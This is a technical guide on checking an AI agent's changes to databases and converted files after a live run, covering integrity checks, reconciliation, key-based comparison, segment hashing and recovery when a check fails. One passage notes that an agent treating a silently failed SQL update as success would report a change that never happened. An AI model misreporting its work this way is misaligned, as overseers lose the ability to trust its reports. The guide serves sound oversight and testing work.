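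Different models may tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. The models tested are now old, and checking files is a different task, but a second model clearly isn't a fully independent check.

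A new session can also inherit a mistake through its instructions. In *Verification Trap* (2026), models wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists when they had been falsely told that the list was already sorted. Similarly, if someone tells the checker that every photograph has a unique name, it may not test for duplicate names.

The checker also needs something to compare the result with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no outside specification can only check code against itself. Similarly, a model given a folder of 9,988 photographs sorted by year, but not the first manifest, can't detect that there used to be 12 more.

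Comparing manifests avoids much of this, because the hashing program doesn't rely on the agent's understanding of the job. The plan could still contain the agent's mistake, so a person should check it or produce it with a separate script. If the agent writes the comparison script, someone can read it in a few minutes, since the core is only a few lines long.

Before relying on the check, the tester should try it on deliberately damaged files, as with the rehearsal script, and on a correctly sorted copy, which it should accept. Sion and April's study shows why the correct copy matters. Their test program ran some tests without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program, including the correct one. This fault, which the researchers discovered only after the runs, accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid.

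## Checking databases and converted data after a live run

A manifest of file hashes works well when most files should stay the same. If an agent merges duplicate customers in an accounting database, the database file's hash changes, but it would also change if the agent deleted every customer. Converting a folder of old documents changes every hash in the folder. For jobs like these, the tester has to compare the files' contents.

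One way to check the data after a live run is to test invariants, which are properties the job must leave unchanged, such as the total of all payments. Another is reconciliation, which compares counts, totals or records from two sources that ought to agree, such as a ledger and a bank statement. The slowest and most thorough way is to match each old record with its new version and compare every field. Most of these checks need a copy of the data, or at least its totals, from before the run. If the job uses write-audit-publish, the checks can run before anyone else sees the new data.

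### The database's own checks

Most databases can check their own storage. In SQLite, a small database that keeps everything in one file, the command is `PRAGMA integrity_check`. According to SQLite's *Documentation Source Text*, the command looks for missing pages, malformed records, missing index entries and similar faults. It stops after 100 errors unless the user sets a higher limit, so a report of exactly 100 errors may be incomplete.

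PostgreSQL's amcheck module verifies the logical consistency of a table's structure (PostgreSQL, *amcheck*). A companion program, pg_amcheck, runs it on whole databases but silently skips the kinds of table and index it doesn't support (PostgreSQL, *pg_amcheck*).

These commands find damage from a failing disk or a crash. They can't detect that Ana's payment is recorded under another customer, because the database stores a wrong customer number the same way as the right one. They are still worth running first, because a damaged index can hide rows from later checks.

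The next check is for broken references. A payment is orphaned if its customer number no longer belongs to any customer, for example because the agent deleted the duplicate record before moving its payments. A foreign key normally prevents this, but SQLite enforces foreign keys only on connections where enforcement is turned on, and it may have been off on the agent's connection. The command `PRAGMA foreign_key_check` finds orphans, which SQLite's integrity check doesn't look for.

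Catalyst Cooperative's *Source code for pudl.validate.integrity* shows the same check in regular use. The group, which publishes data about the US energy system, loads its tables in an order that would violate foreign key constraints, so it leaves enforcement off and checks for orphaned rows after loading all the data.

A foreign key can also hide a loss, because some databases have a rule that deleting a customer deletes that customer's payments too. If an agent removes a duplicate customer record too early, the database deletes the payments attached to it and leaves no orphans to reveal the loss.

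### Rules the database doesn't know

Foreign-key, uniqueness and single-row constraints cover only some of the rules data must follow. In most databases, you can't declare a rule that an instructor may advise at most five students, because checking it requires counting rows. Programs usually enforce such rules, so an agent that writes directly to the database bypasses those checks.

In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) tested whether language models compensate when a database does not declare a rule. They chose six such rules, including the limit of five students, and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write the SQL (database commands) for a change affecting each one. Each model tried every change five times.

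When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 answers contained a check. This test was partly unfair because no model could have guessed the limit of five, but other rules were ordinary, such as that two people can't share an ID number. When the prompt listed all six rules, 55 of the 60 answers contained a check. In 40 of them, the check was a condition on the change itself, so if the condition fails, the command changes no rows and reports no error. An agent that treats the lack of an error as success would then report a change that never happened. The researchers read the SQL but didn't run it, so the figures describe what the models wrote, not damage to a database.

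After a run, the tester can turn each rule into a query that lists violations. This one should return nothing:

```sql
SELECT advisor_id, count(*) FROM students
GROUP BY advisor_id HAVING count(*) > 5;
```

Rows with no advisor form a group of their own, so if the table allows them, the query needs to leave them out.

### Counting what went in and what came out

Newly loaded data can follow every declared rule and still connect the records wrongly. *Agents Propose, Code Verifies, Humans Decide* (Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public study of respiratory viruses. The study's clinical data comes in seven files, and the subject numbers restart at 1 in each. If a program keeps one row per subject number, the table loads without an error, but it holds 30 people instead of 151 and links most samples to the wrong person.

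Counting the samples would not reveal this, because every sample is present and assigned to a person, but counting the people would. The tester therefore needs an expected row count for each table, taken from the source files rather than from the agent.

Rankothge and colleagues built a loader that counts after every batch. It sets aside any row it can't place, together with the reason, and then checks that

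rows prepared = rows loaded + rows set aside.

If the numbers don't match, the loader reverses that batch. It loaded four datasets with a total of 45.1 million values, and the numbers matched each time.

The list of rejected rows can be more useful than the count. In an earlier version of one dataset, the loader set aside 32,453 rows as duplicates, but they were different measurements that appeared under the same gene name because the export had lost two columns of identifiers. A program that removed repeats would have deleted real data.

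When an agent moves data between two kinds of database, it can leave out columns or whole tables. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) describes agents that move tables from SQLite to MongoDB, which stores records as nested documents. An agent may overlook some columns in a wide table, or decide that a whole table is obsolete. A script therefore works out the likely destination of every column and flags each source value that has no match there. A person then checks only the flagged values.

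### A ledger with 50,000 payments

Suppose a company's ledger holds 50,000 payments, and an agent has to merge 300 duplicate customer records. A person has approved a merge list that pairs each old customer number with its replacement. The agent should update the customer number on the affected payments, remove the duplicate records and change nothing else.

The agent makes two mistakes, both with $120 payments. It assigns payment 18204 to customer 412 instead of customer 311, and payment 40377 to customer 688 instead of customer 530.

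| Check | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| number of payments | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| total of all payments | $6,214,380.50 | $6,214,380.50 |
| orphaned payments | 0 | 0 |
| total for customer 311 | $1,440 | $1,320 |
| total for customer 412 | $600 | $720 |
| total for customer 530 | $960 | $840 |
| total for customer 688 | $360 | $480 |

The count and the grand total agree because no payment has disappeared or changed in amount. Only the totals per customer show the mistakes. The tester calculates each customer's expected total by adding up the old totals of every record that the merge list combines into that customer.

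Had the agent exchanged the two payments between customers 311 and 530, even those totals would agree. The mistake could still matter. If one payment arrived in March and the other in June, a customer who paid on time might get a late fee. Finding it takes a comparison by key, which matches payments by their own numbers. If *m*(*c*) is the customer that *c* becomes under the merge list, or *c* itself if it isn't on the list, then for every payment *i*

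customer after(*i*) = *m*(customer before(*i*)),

and the amount and date are the same as before. In PostgreSQL, this query lists every payment that breaks the rule:

```sql
SELECT b.id AS old_id, p.id AS new_id
FROM payments_before b
LEFT JOIN merges m ON m.old_customer = b.customer_id
FULL JOIN payments p ON p.id = b.id
WHERE p.id IS DISTINCT FROM b.id
   OR p.customer_id IS DISTINCT FROM coalesce(m.new_customer, b.customer_id)
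   OR p.amount IS DISTINCT FROM b.amount
   OR p.paid_on IS DISTINCT FROM b.paid_on;
```

It also finds missing payments, extra payments and merges that silently changed no rows. `IS DISTINCT FROM` matters because the ordinary "not equal" sign returns neither true nor false when one of the values is empty (`NULL`), so a query using it would miss a payment whose date the agent had erased.

Comparing the ledger with an outside source, such as a bank statement, is the only check in this example that doesn't depend on an earlier copy of the ledger. The tester can match payments by date, amount and reference. Some differences aren't errors, since a bank may combine a day's card payments into one line or deduct a fee. Bank statements don't contain the company's customer numbers, so the tester can use them to find a payment filed under the wrong customer only if they name the payer.

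| Check | Customer deleted, payments left behind | Ten payments deleted | Two payments given to the wrong customers | Two equal payments exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| storage integrity | misses it | misses it | misses it | misses it |
| orphaned references | catches it | misses it | misses it | misses it |
| row count and grand total | misses it | catches it | misses it | misses it |
| totals per customer | catches it | catches it | catches it | misses it |
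| comparison by key | catches it | catches it | catches it | catches it |
| bank statement | misses it | catches it | only if it names the payer | only if it names the payer |

Comparing 50,000 payments by key takes seconds, so there is little reason to check only the totals. Totals are more useful when no full copy from before the run exists, because a monthly report may still include them.

### Comparing large tables by segment

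If the old copy is on another server, comparing by key means moving every row across the network. Comparing hashes of segments avoids most of that transfer. Suppose a table has 1,048,576 rows, numbered from 1, and one of them has changed.

1. Divide the numbers into 1,024 segments of 1,024 rows each.
2. On each server, compute a hash of every row and add up the hashes in each segment. The result is 1,024 totals per server.
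3. Compare the totals. Here 1,023 of them agree. The one for rows 510,977 to 512,000 doesn't.
4. Fetch those 1,024 rows from each server and compare them one by one.

Each server sends 1,024 hashes and 1,024 rows instead of more than a million rows. With *n* rows, *k* segments and one altered row, each server sends *k* + *n*/*k* items. This total is smallest when *k* is the square root of *n*, so 1,024 segments suit this table. The servers still read every row to compute the hashes, so the method reduces network traffic but not disk reads.

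In PostgreSQL, one query on each server produces the segment totals, as long as both tables have the same columns in the same order:

```sql
SELECT (id - 1) / 1024 AS segment, count(*),
       sum(('x' || left(md5(p::text), 15))::bit(60)::bigint)
FROM payments p GROUP BY segment;
```

Free tools do the same between different kinds of database. In the example in its *Technical explanation*, data-diff splits a table into ten segments and keeps dividing any segment that differs until the piece is small enough to fetch. Reladiff uses the same method, according to its own *Technical explanation*. SYNQ, which sells data-monitoring software, first compares one total for the whole table and then up to 1,024 segments at a time.

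The tools let users choose which columns to hash, and after an agent's run the hash should cover every column that matters. A common shortcut is to hash only the row number and an `updated_at` column, which records the time of the last change. data-diff suggests this for people who trust that column enough, but they shouldn't trust it here. The company's own software often fills it in, so an agent that writes directly to the database may change an amount without updating the time.

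Segment hashes work poorly when many rows have changed. A thousand altered rows scattered at random would affect about 640 of the 1,024 segments, and the script would have to fetch about 650,000 rows. When a job is supposed to change many rows, the tester can first apply the approved changes to the old copy with a trusted script. The live table should then match that copy, so the comparison flags only unintended changes.

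### When other people are writing too

A live ledger keeps changing while an agent works on it. If the table starts with 50,000 rows and customers make 37 payments during the run, it will have 50,037 rows afterwards, and either the agent or someone else could have made any given change.

The cleanest solution is to block other writes during the run, at night for example. If that isn't possible, the agent needs its own database account, and the database needs a log that records each change with the account that made it. The agent's account must not be able to alter the log. The tester can then reconcile the movement:

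rows after = rows before + rows others added − rows others deleted.

The same calculation works for the total of all payments if it includes changes to existing amounts. The 37 payments should also appear in a separate source, such as the payment company's records, because a log can miss changes too.

Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter from its book on running large systems, describes how its engineers make the problem smaller by establishing "trust points", parts of the data that will no longer change and that they can verify once. A company could treat last year's closed accounts this way. An agent that merges customers may still change the customer numbers in those accounts, but the payments' dates and amounts should stay the same, so any difference in them needs an explanation.

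The checks must all read the data as it stood at one moment. If a script counts the payment rows at 2:00 and adds up the payments at 2:05, a payment recorded at 2:03 will be in the total but not the count. Running all the queries in one transaction at PostgreSQL's "repeatable read" level prevents this because they all read the same snapshot.

Another reason to check rules after the run, even if the agent checked them during it, is that other programs may write to the database at the same time. If an instructor is limited to five students, two programs can each count four, each add one, and leave the instructor with six. This can happen under PostgreSQL's default settings because neither program can read the other's uncommitted change. Only one of the answers that Kalumin and Deshpande collected used the database's general protection against this.

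### Converted files and fields

The most natural way to check a conversion is a round trip, which means converting the result back and comparing it with the original. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) used round trips to test 19 language models on documents from 52 fields of work. In one task, a model split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense and then merged them back in date order, which would reproduce the original ledger if the model made no mistakes.

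After ten round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost about a quarter of the content on average. Most edits went well, but a few that each lost at least ten percentage points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. A handful of clean conversions is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the folder. The models date from early 2026 or before, and results had been improving quickly, so current models probably do better. The four models also tested with basic file and programming tools did slightly worse with them.

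The right check depends on the kind of damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a count of paragraphs or records can reveal. The best models mostly altered content without removing it, which a count can miss. If a recipe calls for 200 g of butter and the converted version has 800 g, the number of ingredients is the same. Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each kind of document that picks out its parts, such as quantities and units. It can treat 200 g and 0.2 kg as equal while heavily penalising 800 g. General measures of text similarity, and a language model acting as judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in these more careful scores.

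A round-trip check can miss an error when both directions share the same mistake. Suppose a script reads a UTF-8 text file as if it were Latin-1 and saves it as UTF-8. The name "José" becomes "JosÃ©". Converting back with the same wrong assumption restores the original exactly, so the check passes even though the converted file is garbled. The check also passes if the agent changes nothing. Some correct conversions, such as rounding to whole cents, can fail the check because they can't be reversed.

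Each kind of field therefore needs its own check too.

| What the agent converts | Typical error | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| text encoding | "José" becomes "JosÃ©" | a search for `Ã` and for the symbol that replaces unreadable characters |
| dates | 3 April becomes 4 March | the earliest and latest dates, then a comparison by record |
| units | some weights stay in pounds | new value divided by old value, which should be about 0.4536 for every record in kilograms |
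| decimal commas | 1.234 (over a thousand) becomes 1.234 (just over one) | the largest value and the total |
| reference numbers | `00731` becomes `731` | the length of each number, compared as text |
| documents | formulas, footnotes or comments disappear | counts of each, taken with a program that reads the format |

A check of the overall distribution isn't enough, because it can miss wrongly converted dates. Many programs read 03/04/2026 with the month first and switch to the day first only when the month would be above 12. In a file written with the day first, they would get 132 of a year's 365 dates (36%) wrong without reporting an error. If all the payments came from April, those from the first 12 days would be spread over every month, always on the 4th, which is easy to spot. But if payments were spread evenly over the year, the number in each month would stay the same. Comparing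 each date with its original would find the error in both cases.

Testers can check decimal precision by comparing totals, as long as they know what difference to expect. If 50,000 amounts have several decimal places, rounding them to the nearest cent usually changes the total by less than $2, because the errors mostly cancel out. Cutting off the extra digits instead would lower the total by about $250.

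Documents should be checked for internal structure as well as appearance. If an agent replaces every formula in a spreadsheet with its current result, the spreadsheet looks the same on the screen. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit documents, checks for working formulas, heading levels and required text, and for changes to parts that the agent should have left alone. Its checking programs caught 174 of 180 errors that the researchers had planted in correct documents. Page counts are a weaker test because a different font can add a page even when no text is missing.

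A person should also compare a sample of the results with the originals, side by side. This finds problems that nobody thought to write a check for, such as a table in the wrong chapter. A random sample easily misses rare errors, so the person should also check the largest amounts and the originals that are hardest to convert, such as faded scans.

### Errors that survive every check

Suppose an agent is entering amounts from photographed receipts into a ledger, and it records the wrong amount, $48.20, from a blurred one. The storage is sound, the record has a valid customer, the number of records is right, the amount is ordinary, and there is no earlier record to compare it with. The bank statement will show the true amount if the company paid by card. If it paid in cash, only someone who looks at the receipt can find the error, and the receipt may be unreadable.

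The tests of checking programs provide little evidence about whether they catch wrong but plausible numbers. Rankothge and colleagues planted nine errors in their data, and their loader recorded or set aside all nine. But each error left a visible mark, such as a missing cell, a repeated row or the word "high" in a column of numbers, and none replaced a number with another plausible one.

Two other kinds of error are just as hard to find. If the merge list wrongly combines two people who share an email address, every comparison with the list will still pass. And if the old ledger already contained a mistake, the new one will contain it too, so comparing them won't reveal it.

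Preventing invented values is easier than finding them. In the loader that Rankothge and colleagues describe, language models decide how the tables fit together, but ordinary code copies the values. If a model has to read the values itself, as with receipts, the tester can require it to record the file and line that each value came from, and to leave a field empty if it can't read the source. If the model guesses anyway, a person can use the recorded source to check a doubtful value in seconds.

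### When a check fails

Google warns that bad data spreads. Other programs copy it, new records refer to it, and every later change makes the old backup harder to use. The first hour after a failed check is therefore worth planning in advance. Google gives its engineers written instructions for each kind of failure.

1. **Stop further writes.** End the agent's process, withdraw its credentials, and pause the jobs that copy or send data from the affected tables. If the damage might be large, make the database read-only for everyone.
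2. **Keep the evidence.** Save a copy of the damaged data, the output of the check, the harness's log and the approved plan, and make sure no automatic clean-up deletes the old backups. Then run the same check on the copy from before the run, with the old figures as the expected ones. If it fails there too, the check is faulty or the problem is older than the agent's work.
3. **Find the first bad batch.** If the tester saved a snapshot after each batch, there is no need to check them all. Checking the middle one shows which half the damage began in, so five checks are enough for 20 batches. This works if the damage remains visible in every later snapshot.
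4. **Restore or repair.** Restoring is safer if nobody knows how far the damage goes. It also removes everything that other people have entered since the snapshot, and merging their work back in can take longer than the restore. If a comparison by key has produced a complete list of wrong records, a repair is usually better.
5. **Check again.** Run every check, not only the one that failed, because a repair can break something else. Reports, invoices and exports that used the wrong data need correcting too.

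For the two misplaced payments, a repair takes two commands, which the tester can rehearse on the saved copy. The first is:

```sql
UPDATE payments SET customer_id = 311
WHERE id = 18204 AND customer_id = 412;
```

The second condition keeps the command from overwriting a correction that someone may already have made by hand. The command should report one changed row. If it reports zero, somebody else has altered the payment, and a person has to find out why before going on.

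A check that has found a real problem is worth keeping. Gmail's engineers run most of their checks every day, and according to Google, each one has detected faults in live data. Google also found that engineers abandon checks that flag every harmless change, and it advises testing only for failures that would be disastrous for users. The company with the ledger might run two checks every night, one for orphaned payments and one that compares the day's total with the bank's.
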